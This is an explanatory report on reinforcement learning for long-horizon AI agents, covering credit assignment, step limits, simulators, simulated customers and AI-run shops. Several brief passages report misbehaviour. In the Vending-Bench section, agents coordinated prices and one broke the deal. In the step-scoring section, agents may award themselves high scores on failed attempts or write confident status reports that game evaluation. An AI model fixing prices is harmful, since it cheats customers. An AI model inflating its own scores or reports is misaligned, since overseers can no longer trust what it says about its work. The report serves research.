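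A model can fail at a longer task even when the task only adds more of the same steps. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), the same 1.7-billion-parameter model learned four-step workflows perfectly by imitating correct examples, but then completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none of the sixteen-step ones. Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation, because the model also became less accurate at individual steps. Even when given a correct history up to that point, it chose the right action only 68.8% of the time on the later steps of the eight-step tasks, and 50.4% on those of the sixteen-step tasks. The longer workflows also gave the model more and larger files to keep track of, which may have contributed to the decline, and training by imitation may transfer less well than the reinforcement learning in the Sudoku study.

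### Reusing old attempts

Policy gradients have another expensive habit, which is that they mostly learn from fresh attempts by the current model. Q-learning, an older approach, can use attempts from any time and any source, and so might seem the natural answer to a shortage of them. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how well things will eventually go if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves that estimate towards

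$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the immediate reward $r$ plus the estimated value of the best action in the next situation $s'$. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight. News of a final reward thus travels backwards through the task one step at a time, and each step gets an estimate of its own.

Seohong Park, a reinforcement learning researcher, writes in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that methods of this type can teach a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes of real-world practice. A robot would take months to produce as many samples as developers use for reinforcement learning on a language model, and someone would have to stand by to reset it. But Park doubts that current versions of these methods work on problems that need more than about a hundred meaningful decisions. The target in the formula contains another estimate, whose errors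 accumulate as the method works backwards. If each step added an error of 1% of the final reward, the total error after a hundred steps could be as large as the reward.

Park and colleagues tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) on simulated robots that had to make more than 1,000 small movements to rearrange cubes, solve puzzles or walk through mazes. They removed most other possible causes of failure. The algorithms didn't have to explore, because they learned from recorded data that covered the necessary behaviour, and they received exact data on the robot's situation instead of camera images. The datasets were up to 1,000 times larger than usual, at about a billion samples. None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below the maximum. Larger models and longer training didn't fix this.

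Shortening the chain of estimates helped. One technique adds up the actual rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate. With 10-step jumps, a 1,000-step task needs 100 links instead of 1,000. Splitting the problem between a high-level planner and a low-level controller worked even better. Park warns that most such techniques reduce the problem only by a constant factor, so it would return on a long enough task. According to *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shortening can also discard information the learner needs, and in some cases no algorithm can make it safe. For example, a customer-service agent that learns only from ten-step excerpts can't connect a complaint at step 60 with a promise at step 2.

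Policy gradients have much less of this accumulated bias but more of the random noise in the purchasing example. More attempts reduce the noise, whereas a billion samples didn't remove the bias. This may partly explain why laboratories still use policy gradients even though the method wastes so many attempts.

### Steps the task doesn't need

An agent can also make its own attempts longer by wandering. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to use websites, with different limits on the number of steps per attempt. They tested it on two collections of web tasks and got these success rates:

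| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

With a fixed limit of 30 steps, training made the agent worse on WebVoyager than no training. Most WebArena tasks take only about six steps, so a limit of 30 left plenty of room for pointless ones. The training method kept only successful attempts and taught the model to repeat everything in them. In a smaller experiment with a limit of 20, Shen and colleagues read through the attempts and found that the agent had at first learned to associate going back and clicking random links with success, because successful attempts happened to include those actions. With a limit of 5, the agent learned quickly but then began to stop too early, even when it had time left.

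The best step limit depends on the task. In *Elastic Horizon*, raising a fixed limit from 15 to 50 steps improved a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on AppWorld from 21.5% to 31.1%, but lowered it from 66.9% to 60.4% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly. A model twice the size showed the same pattern. Across limits from 10 to 80, rewards levelled off somewhere between 30 and 60 steps on AppWorld and between 20 and 50 on BFCL, while each attempt kept using more computation. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that research questions online. An agent limited to 75 turns from the start did no better early on than one limited to 25, and then got worse.

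These experiments changed the maximum number of steps the agent could take without changing how many the task required, so they are weaker evidence about long tasks than the Sudoku study. A developer can lower the limit to stop an agent from taking needless steps, but that won't shorten a project that needs a thousand decisions.

The evidence also comes from small models and fairly short attempts. Most of the language models trained in these studies had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though some in the workflow experiments had 27 billion, and the training attempts ran to tens of steps. Only Park's simulated robots took more than a thousand steps, each a tiny movement. Stronger models may have an easier time, because steps an agent already performs reliably add little noise. In the purchasing example, an order the agent gets right 99% of the time contributes only about 4% as much variance as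 one it decides by a coin toss. A thousand such orders would obscure the effect of one uncertain choice about as much as forty coin tosses would. But noise from outside the agent, such as a competitor's bankruptcy or a sudden market shift, doesn't shrink as the agent improves.

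## Getting more feedback out of each attempt

Every attempt leaves a full record of what the agent did and saw, but plain GRPO uses only the final score. When attempts are scarce, developers can try to learn from the rest of the record. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 recent papers by Chen and colleagues, found this approach throughout the field. Researchers produce step-by-step signals both to train agents and to evaluate them.

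Any information beyond an attempt's pass/fail result has to come from comparing attempts, from messages the environment produces along the way, or from what the model already knows about good work. Dividing up the result more cleverly doesn't add information.

### Credit in hindsight

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen opens the fridge 10% of the time, but 30% of the time in attempts that go on to succeed. Opening the fridge is three times as likely given success, which suggests that it helps. Hindsight credit assignment, an idea from 2019, multiplies the credit for an action by this ratio:

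$$\rho = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{P(a \mid s)}$$

Here $a$ is the action and $s$ is the situation in which the agent took it. The top line is hard to estimate for an agent that can write almost anything.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that uses the model itself to help assign credit to each action. After a successful attempt, HCAPO adds the outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model now gives each action it took. It divides this probability by the average for the whole attempt, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and uses it to adjust the ordinary GRPO credit. The model only has to score existing text, so the extra work takes about 8% of the training time.

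The shortcut of dividing by the attempt's average changes what the score measures. An agent may look around on entering a room whether or not it later succeeds. The true ratio for that action is 1, but HCAPO can give it above-average credit because it is routine. The model also tended to underrate early preparation, such as walking to a cupboard, even when the task was impossible without it. Tan and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each step's value with the next step's. That passes credit back by only one step, so it would do little for preparation that helps hundreds of steps later.

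Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, get the ratio without asking the model. By Bayes' rule,

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the chance of eventual success from situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation the action leads to. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time from the kitchen and 60% of the time once the fridge is open, the ratio is again 3. Training now needs one number per situation instead of a probability for every possible action.

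To estimate these numbers, Zhu and colleagues pool eight attempts at the same task and merge identical situations. They give success a value of 1 and failure a value of 0, then work backwards, averaging over what the agent did next from each situation and taking off 5% per step so that detours lower the value. The credit for a step is the logarithm of the ratio. Returning to an earlier situation cancels the credit the agent gained by leaving it, so going in circles adds no credit overall. The method then compares this credit with that of other actions from the same situation and adds the result to the GRPO credit.

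Both groups trained small Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Benchmark and model size | GRPO in Tan and colleagues | HCAPO | GRPO in Zhu and colleagues | GraphHCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 87.0 | 71.1 | 95.7 |
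| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6 | 91.4 | 73.4 | 96.9 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 68.5 | 64.1 | 81.3 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 82.4 |

The GRPO baselines differ on WebShop. For the larger model, GRPO scores higher in Zhu and colleagues' comparison than HCAPO does in Tan and colleagues' results. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from an earlier paper, so some of HCAPO's apparent gain may come from a weak baseline. On ALFWorld, HCAPO outperforms both GRPO baselines. With averaging between steps, the larger HCAPO model reached 96.9% on ALFWorld.

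GraphHCA's formula assumes that an action always has the same result in a given situation, and that the chance of success depends only on the agent's current situation. Its estimates also need situations to recur. A step from a situation that appears only once in the eight attempts gets no extra credit, and if nothing recurs the method reduces to GRPO. These conditions fit a simulated house with a few rooms and cupboards much better than they fit running a company. Both methods also need at least one success to work backwards from.

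### Citing the steps that mattered

A search agent can often recognise which of its searches turned up something useful, even if it never sees the same page of results twice. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train agents that answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. When the record of an attempt gets too long for the model to handle, the agent writes a summary, cites by number the turns that supplied important evidence, and continues from the summary alone. If the attempt succeeds, training gives the cited turns extra credit.

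An agent could exploit this by citing every turn. Yin and colleagues therefore check its citations against other attempts at the same question. They treat two searches as the same if they return mostly the same documents. A search cited by at least two successful attempts and no failed ones gets a larger boost. One cited by both successful and failed attempts gets no boost, and one cited by at least two failed attempts and no successful ones gets a heavier penalty.

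On BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of such questions, Qwen3-8B reached 40.6% accuracy with Self-Credit, compared with 27.7% with GRPO. Qwen3-32B reached 47.0%, compared with 33.3%. Some of the improvement came from the summaries, which make long attempts easier to manage. A method that used summaries without the extra credit reached 32.1% and 36.9%, so the credit itself accounts for 8.5 and 10.1 percentage points. The test set contains only 83 questions, so the 8.5-point gain amounts to about seven questions.

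Without the penalties, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.5%, slightly worse than with GRPO, because it kept searching instead of settling on an answer. Yin and colleagues also tried trusting the model's citations without checking them against other attempts. The smaller model then did worse than with summaries alone (28.9%), while the larger one did better (41.0%). Each difference is only about three questions, but the pattern fits Greenblatt's argument that models' assessments of their own work are becoming good enough to learn from.

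### Scoring steps along the way

HCAPO, GraphHCA and Self-Credit all assign credit only after the outcome is known. A process reward model scores intermediate steps directly, so once trained, it can give feedback during an attempt. Developers can train one on steps that people have labelled as good or bad. They can also restart an agent many times from the same point partway through a task and count how often it succeeds. Labelling is expensive, and restarting takes a lot of work when tasks are long. Evaluating just the halfway point of a month-long project with sixteen restarts would take eight months of work in total.

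Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, use the agent itself to judge its progress instead of training a separate judge. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of how it is doing, which helps it choose the action. A program also converts the assessment into a score of +0.1, 0 or −0.1, and training adds these scores to the outcome reward.

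With Qwen3-4B, GRPO alone reached 86.7% on ALFWorld. Having the agent write assessments of its progress raised this to 91.4%, and also rewarding it for them raised it to 96.9%. On WebShop the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%, so most of the gain there came from writing the assessments rather than from the extra reward.

The step scores go into one total for the attempt, and every step still gets the same credit. But the scores can help when every attempt fails, and hindsight can't. Eight failed attempts may have eight different totals, so training can favour the ones that seemed to get furthest.

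The agent may learn to give itself high scores even when it fails. If success is worth 1 point, an agent that approved every step of a failed 50-step attempt would earn 5. Wang and colleagues limit this by ignoring the scores for the first 40 training updates, phasing them in over the next ten, and phasing them out again between updates 70 and 80. The delay gives the agent time to become a better judge, and removing the scores at the end makes training depend on real outcomes again. Such a correction is hard to apply to very long tasks because real outcomes are scarce.

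A judge trained on outcomes can also be too inaccurate to help. PPO, an older training method, uses a second model called a critic to predict the final reward from each point in an attempt. In figures that Tan and colleagues use for comparison, PPO scored slightly higher than GRPO on ALFWorld with 7-billion-parameter models (80.4% against 77.6%), but much lower with 1.5-billion-parameter models (54.4% against 72.8%).

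Chen and colleagues warn that if researchers train and evaluate an agent using the same assumptions about what progress looks like, its score can rise without its work getting better. For example, an agent that learned to write confident status reports might score well in both training and evaluation.

### When finer credit is worth its noise

Step-level credit distinguishes good steps from bad ones, but it often relies on very little data. Eight attempts at a task give eight outcomes to compare, whereas only two or three of them may have passed through a particular situation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how much weight each kind of credit deserves. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the best weight for the step-level one is

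$$\lambda = \frac{M_E}{M_E + M_S}$$

where $M_E$ and $M_S$ are the average squared errors of the attempt-level and step-level estimates. A step-level estimate with three times the squared error should therefore still get a quarter of the weight. It deserves more at points where the agent's choice makes a large difference to the result, because giving every action the same credit is most misleading there.

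Nobody can observe these errors directly during training, so the method, GACA, uses the agent's uncertainty as a rough guide. When the agent writes something less probable, by its own estimates, than the rest of the attempt, GACA shifts weight towards step-level credit.

These are the results on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Credit used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Attempt-level only | 85.9% |
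| Step-level only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture (half of each) | 93.1% |
| Mixture that varies by step (GACA) | 96.9% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

Step-level credit alone was no better than attempt-level credit, and most of the gain came from using both. Shuffled weights did worse than a fixed mixture, so it matters which steps get the finer credit. The researchers also had a trained agent respond repeatedly at 64 points in its attempts. Two responses led to different actions 18% of the time at the more uncertain points and 10% at the others. The method seems to find points where the agent has a real choice, though this doesn't show that the choice affected the outcome.

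GACA's attempt-level version reached 85.9%. It is close to plain GRPO, which reached 71% to 73% in the HCAPO and GraphHCA comparisons with the same model on the same benchmark. However, the GACA experiments ran for 300 updates instead of 150 and reported the best result during training. Longer training may therefore achieve much of what finer credit does. A developer can choose either on a household simulator, but on tasks where attempts are scarce, reaching the same success rate with half as many would be a substantial gain.

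### Explanations instead of a score

In a simulated science experiment, an agent connects a wire and reads "wire connected". It would learn more if the simulator added that one end of the battery still had no power. Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, rewrote training environments to give this kind of information. During the first half of training, the environment sometimes suggested useful actions early in an attempt. During the second half, it sometimes gave extra information about the agent's progress midway through an attempt. Every attempt in a group had to get the same help, because otherwise GRPO would reward some attempts for lucky hints instead of better play, and training became unstable.

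Tests used the ordinary environments, without hints. On ScienceWorld, the collection of simulated experiments, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO improved from 28.9% to 34.4%. The average gain across two benchmarks, two model sizes and three training methods was 2.8 percentage points. But one model's score fell from 41% to 34% on tasks where users left out information the agent needed, perhaps because it had learned to follow prompts instead of questioning them.

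The hints didn't help with tasks that were far too hard for the agent. On AppWorld, the simulated everyday apps from the previous section, neither the 4-billion-parameter nor the 8-billion-parameter model earned a positive reward. Pu and colleagues had trained a larger model there, which could already do more than a fifth of the tasks at the start. Hints also require someone who knows what the agent should do next, as the designer of a science simulator does. Nobody has that knowledge about the right next move for a company.

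Ordinary environments often produce explanations that training throws away. For example, a program that fails to compile gets a score of 0 and an error message describing the problem. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses these messages to improve an agent's instructions without changing its weights. A model reads the record of a few attempts, including the scores and any messages, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the instructions. If the new instructions do better on a small batch of tasks, GEPA adds them to a pool. It bases further revisions on the instructions that did best on at least one task, even if their average is lower, so that it doesn't get stuck refining a single idea.

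On the HotpotQA benchmark, an agent has to answer questions by combining facts from several documents. Its original instructions were just to produce a search query. GEPA rewrote them to explain that the first search usually covers only part of the question, and that the second should look for the missing part instead of rephrasing the original question. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the HotpotQA score from 42.3% to 62.3%, while GRPO raised it to 43.3%. Across six benchmarks, the average score was 45.2% before training, 48.9% with GRPO and 54.9% with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Most of GEPA's attempts went into comparing candidate instructions, and only 79 to 737 supplied the lessons that led to its best results.

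GEPA did worse than GRPO on AIME, the mathematics competition (32% against 38%). Better instructions can correct a mistake in how an agent approaches a task, but they may do less for a skill that takes practice. But written lessons can be reused with other models. Instructions that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 percentage points. If an attempt takes a month, a developer would want to keep using its lessons after replacing the model that made it.

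### From fifty steps to a month of work

These experiments involve short tasks. Tan and colleagues allowed 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop, with at most 512 tokens written per step. An agent can therefore write at most 25,600 tokens in an ALFWorld attempt, about 1/4,000 of the earlier estimate for a month-long project. Self-Credit's agents averaged just under 40 turns. Most of the trained models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Several methods now score about 97% on ALFWorld, which makes it hard to tell which is better.

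The methods will probably differ in how well they extend to longer work. GraphHCA depends on identical situations, which become rarer as attempts get longer and diverge. Self-Credit needs only similar actions, but it assumes that each turn contributes independently to the result. In a long project, the value of one decision usually depends on others. Written reflection looks more promising for software, where a month of work produces thousands of error messages, test results and reviewers' comments. It has less feedback to draw on in jobs where mistakes go unnoticed until the end.

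Small models that start with almost no relevant skill may also be a poor guide to what frontier models can learn. A large language model has been trained on textbooks, code reviews and accounts of failed projects, so it can often recognize, before seeing the consequences, that an experiment lacks a control group or that a program ignores an obvious error. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this prior knowledge is why a model can learn more from reading about a failure than from a numerical score. Yin and colleagues found some evidence that models can pick out useful steps. They compared the turns their 8-billion-parameter agent cited with those a stronger model chose as important. The agent's citations scored 69 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, while random citations scored 41.

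This is a good reply to the idea that an agent gets one bit of information from a month of work, but it is less convincing where the model has to correct its own mistakes unaided. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A stronger model that identifies the same steps as important may have the same blind spots. General knowledge of business can rule out a foolish price list, but it can't show which of two sensible ones a particular shop's customers will prefer.

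These methods don't make the final outcome arrive sooner. Hindsight methods can use a month-long attempt only after it ends, and GEPA has to test one set of instructions before it can build on the results. A judge of intermediate steps can give feedback the same day, but its errors may take much longer to show.

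## Replacing real attempts with simulated ones

Better credit assignment lets an agent learn more from each attempt, but someone still has to run the attempt and wait for it to end. A simulator shortens the wait by replacing the outside world with a program that responds to the agent's actions. If the program is accurate enough, a laboratory can run as many attempts as it has the computing power for.

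### Half a billion games of Dota 2

OpenAI's Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, showed in 2019 how far simulated attempts can go. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the system made about 20,000 decisions per game for each of its five players. Chess usually lasts 80 moves and Go 150. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the many games its opponents abandoned.

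OpenAI (2019) reported that the system played the equivalent of 45,000 years against itself in ten months, long enough for about half a billion games. OpenAI had expected to need new ideas for handling such long games, but an existing training method worked at sufficient scale.

The number of games is only part of the explanation. Each game ran at about half normal speed, because OpenAI could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. (At 250 years of play a day, about 180,000 games must have been in progress at any time.) A game could take up to two hours at that speed, so waiting for complete games would have meant updating the model only once every two hours. Instead, the machines sent in data after every 34 seconds of play and fetched a new version of the model about once a minute.

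Few 34-second fragments of a Dota game contain a victory. OpenAI Five could still learn from them because it also earned rewards for things like collecting resources, which OpenAI's team chose using their knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues considered these extra rewards important. The system's training horizon was also shorter than a full game. It was about three minutes at first, and extending it to between 6 and 12 minutes made the system win more often. OpenAI Five therefore coped with a long game partly because it rarely had to learn from the ending. Choosing such rewards requires knowing which early signs lead to success, and company founders know much less about this in their businesses than Dota players do in their game.

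OpenAI's simulator was also perfect, because the system practised on the same game it had to win. Even so, OpenAI allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters. With 25 characters, the system kept improving, but too slowly to reach professional level in time. When the publisher changed the rules, engineers had to adapt the model, the last time only eight days before the championship match. Markets change too, but there is no exact copy of the changed market to practise in.

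### A year of running a vending machine

The simulators that developers use for language agents usually have four parts: a record of the current situation, rules for how actions change it, a score, and a clock. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes one in which an agent runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, starting with $500. The program tracks the agent's money and the stock in its storeroom and machine. If the agent emails a wholesaler, a simulated supplier replies, sometimes with an outrageous price. Sales depend on the agent's prices, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

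A Vending-Bench run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A slide in *Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs co-founder Petersson, lists about 2,000 turns for the benchmark and 175 or fewer for the others shown. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that agents often got worse over long runs even though each part of the job was simple. As of autumn 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished the simulated year with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2*.

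Andon Labs built Vending-Bench 2 to test agents, but a laboratory could train them in a similar simulation. Training this way would save more time than computing power. An agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, about as many as the earlier estimate for a month-long project, so that example's budget of $10^{13}$ tokens would cover only 100,000 to 170,000 simulated years. At 100 tokens a second, each simulated year would take 7 to 12 days. The laboratory could therefore fit about 30 to 50 successive rounds of learning into a year, instead of the one round that year-long real attempts would allow.

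Simulation saves the most time on tasks that involve a lot of waiting. Gaia2, a benchmark described in *The Agent Board* (2026), gives agents a waiting tool that makes hours of simulated time pass in minutes. An agent that only had to plant a crop and return at harvest could get through a season almost at once, provided the simulator could predict how the crop would grow.

The score can also reward behavior that developers don't want. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that agents began coordinating prices by email in a version of the benchmark with competing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then undercut it. If developers trained agents on bank balance alone, they would reinforce price-fixing whenever it raised the balance, even though a real business could be prosecuted for it.

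Other researchers have built simulated supermarkets and online shops. *AutoVend* (2026) mentions one simulation with up to four online stores that share a warehouse. These environments test how an agent handles the later effects of its decisions, such as cash tied up in unsold stock. Most shorter benchmarks don't test for such effects.

### Environments written by other agents

Building these simulators by hand is expensive and hard to scale up, according to *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026). *SPADE* (2026) cites a project whose researchers built 400 environments by hand. More recent projects use language models to do most of the building. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a system that generated 1,000 environments for everyday situations, each with its own code, database and tools. Agents trained only in these environments did well on three benchmarks that the environments hadn't been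 designed for.

Software is the easiest case, because a container can run the real program instead of an imitation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which one agent sets up the project, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem description. In another system, agents break working environments to create faults for other agents to repair.

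Generating environments shifts much of the work from writing them to checking them. For *MintAct* (2026), a coding agent built imitation desktop and phone apps and revised them until the tasks were solvable. A language model then judged whether the agent in training had completed each task, so any mistakes in its judgments affected the reward. A fixed set of environments also becomes too easy as the agent improves, so *SPADE* trains the model that designs the environments alongside the agent that uses them.

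Generated environments also tend to be too tidy. *Learning to Act under Noise* warns that agents train in idealised conditions and then have to work in imperfect ones. An agent that has only seen searches return the right page may not know what to do when a search returns nothing.

### Customers played by language models

Many jobs involve other people, and developers often use a language model to play them. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much difference this makes. They used τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. They kept the agent the same and compared 451 people playing the customers in 165 tasks with 31 language models playing the same role.

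The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulated customers made the job easier by giving all their details at the start, staying polite and working around the agent's mistakes. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29%. An agent trained with such customers would gain little practice in getting an order number from an impatient person.

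More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The best simulator scored 76.0 for its resemblance to people, while people scored 92.7 for their resemblance to each other. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored lower than the best simulator. When Zhou and colleagues told one model how real customers behave, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

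They also found a problem with the automatic reward. τ-bench checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. People rated 70.6% of the attempts that failed this check as successful, and a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. Faults in the tasks may explain some of the disagreement, and a customer can be happy because the agent broke the airline's rules. But an agent rewarded by this check would often learn to repeat conversations that left customers dissatisfied. The people in the study were playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake might be harder still.

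Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025) say in *AutoForge* that simulated users also behave unstably, which makes training harder. An agent may fail because the simulated user lost track of its request, and ordinary GRPO would penalise the agent for that failure.

Language models can also simulate the rest of the world, such as the stock system and the bank, without anyone having to write code for it. But *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that they invent facts, contradict themselves and lose track of what has happened. These errors matter more in long runs. If a model simulating a stock system gets 99.9% of its replies right, it has only about a 14% chance of getting through 2,000 replies without a mistake, and one wrong stock level can affect every later order. A database can keep stock levels correct, but not a customer's opinion of the shop, because an opinion has no correct value to store.

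### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic tried a real version of the vending business by letting its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". Among other mistakes, Claudius sold tungsten cubes to the staff at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, working out which of them helped is also a credit-assignment problem.

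Many of the remaining failures came from customers who tried to trick the shop. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also announced that a staff member had won election as the business's chief executive.

A simulator will include customers like these only if its designers have thought of them. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, drew on its experience with real machines when it added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2. Improving simulators this way may be one of the best uses for scarce real attempts, because a surprise from a real shop, once added, can occur in every later simulated year. But designers learn slowly from real shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report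 August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines, a little over 500 users and about $14,000 in sales.

More recent tests also drop Vending-Bench's assumption that customers exist. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real businesses that AI models devised and ran. They made 12 sales in total, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales and turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it had spent the least. Three days' profit is a poor measure of a new business, since an agent can do well on it by not trying. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar 72-hour test in which seven agents earned nothing.

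An agent has had more time to run a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs put a Google model in charge of it in April 2026, with human baristas making the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in about its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves. Much of the early spending was on setup, but *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days.

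These results suggest that the simulator leaves out some of the uncertainty of real demand. In Vending-Bench, a formula generates sales when the price is sensible, and an agent can learn that formula by practising, but nobody has a formula for whether people in Stockholm will come to a new café. The results don't measure the gap between simulation and reality as the customer-service study does, because the models, businesses and lengths of time all differ.

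### Replaying events that have already happened

History can sometimes supply the missing facts. Suppose someone asks in January whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. The answer takes five months to arrive, but from then on a developer can ask a model the question and score its forecast immediately.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that already had answers. For each question, the agent could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, but only material from before a cutoff date. The reward used the Brier score, which is normally

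$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 on a variant of this measure and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That is effectively a tie, but the trained model was much smaller and cost about 5% as much to run.

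Replay has to hide the answer from the model. The answer can leak if a publisher updated an old news page after the event, or if the model read about the event in pretraining. Afifi and colleagues used several layers of filtering to keep later information out. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Three open models improved at prediction this way, but training had to wait for the events to happen.

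Replay also can't create new outcomes. A developer can ask a model about the same interest-rate decision a thousand times, but that decision had only one outcome, and the model may memorise it if the question is repeated too often. Afifi and colleagues went through their questions only once.

The biggest limitation is that replay works for predictions, which mostly don't affect the events they predict, but not for most actions. A shop's records show how many umbrellas it sold at £10, but not how many it would have sold at £14, unless it or a similar shop once charged that much. Even then, the shop may have charged £14 only in wet weeks, so an agent that learned from the records could wrongly conclude that high prices attract customers.

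### Which long tasks can be simulated

Whether a simulator could stand in for a long task depends on what someone would need to know to work out how a finished attempt would have ended if one early decision had been different. If a programmer had organised a database differently, running the program would show what followed. But working out how a shop would have done in a different street requires knowing how people who never walked past the actual shop would have behaved.

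| Task | What decides the new ending | What a simulator can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a large program to a new database | The code and the data | Nearly everything |
| Planning a year of deliveries | Distances, vehicles, demand and breakdowns | Most of it, if next year resembles the records |
| Handling customers' complaints | Written policies and people's reactions | The policies exactly, the reactions roughly |
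| Testing a new crop variety | How the plant responds to soil and weather | Little beyond what earlier trials found |
| Launching a new kind of product | Whether strangers want it | The accounts, stock and paperwork |

A task's length is a poor guide to where it belongs in this table. Moving a database could take a team a year and still be easy to simulate. Many jobs also combine decisions that a simulator can handle with others that it can't. An agent could practise payroll and stock control for thousands of simulated years before running a real company, but its choice of product would still depend on guesses about customers made by the simulator's designers.

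For tasks in the middle of the table, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents mostly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people. If the same agents rank highest with both, developers have some reason to trust the simulator. For a new product, the equivalent check is a launch, which takes as long as it did without a simulator.

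## Splitting long tasks and carrying over skill from short ones

A developer might be able to avoid waiting for the final result of a long project in two ways. The developer could split the project into parts and check each part as soon as an agent finishes it (decomposition), or rely on skill from short tasks carrying over to long ones (transfer), as the laboratories are betting it will. How well either works depends on why agents fail at long tasks.

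### Checking every step

An agent that can't repair its mistakes and gets 99% of steps right, instead of the 95% in the earlier example, completes 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts ($0.99^{100}$) and 1,000 steps in about 0.004%. One flawless run of 1,000 steps would take about 23,000 attempts on average.

If a reliable check follows every step, the agent redoes only the steps that fail and finishes after about 1,010 single-step attempts. An imperfect check also helps. If it misses one mistake in ten, the agent completes all 1,000 steps correctly about 36% of the time.

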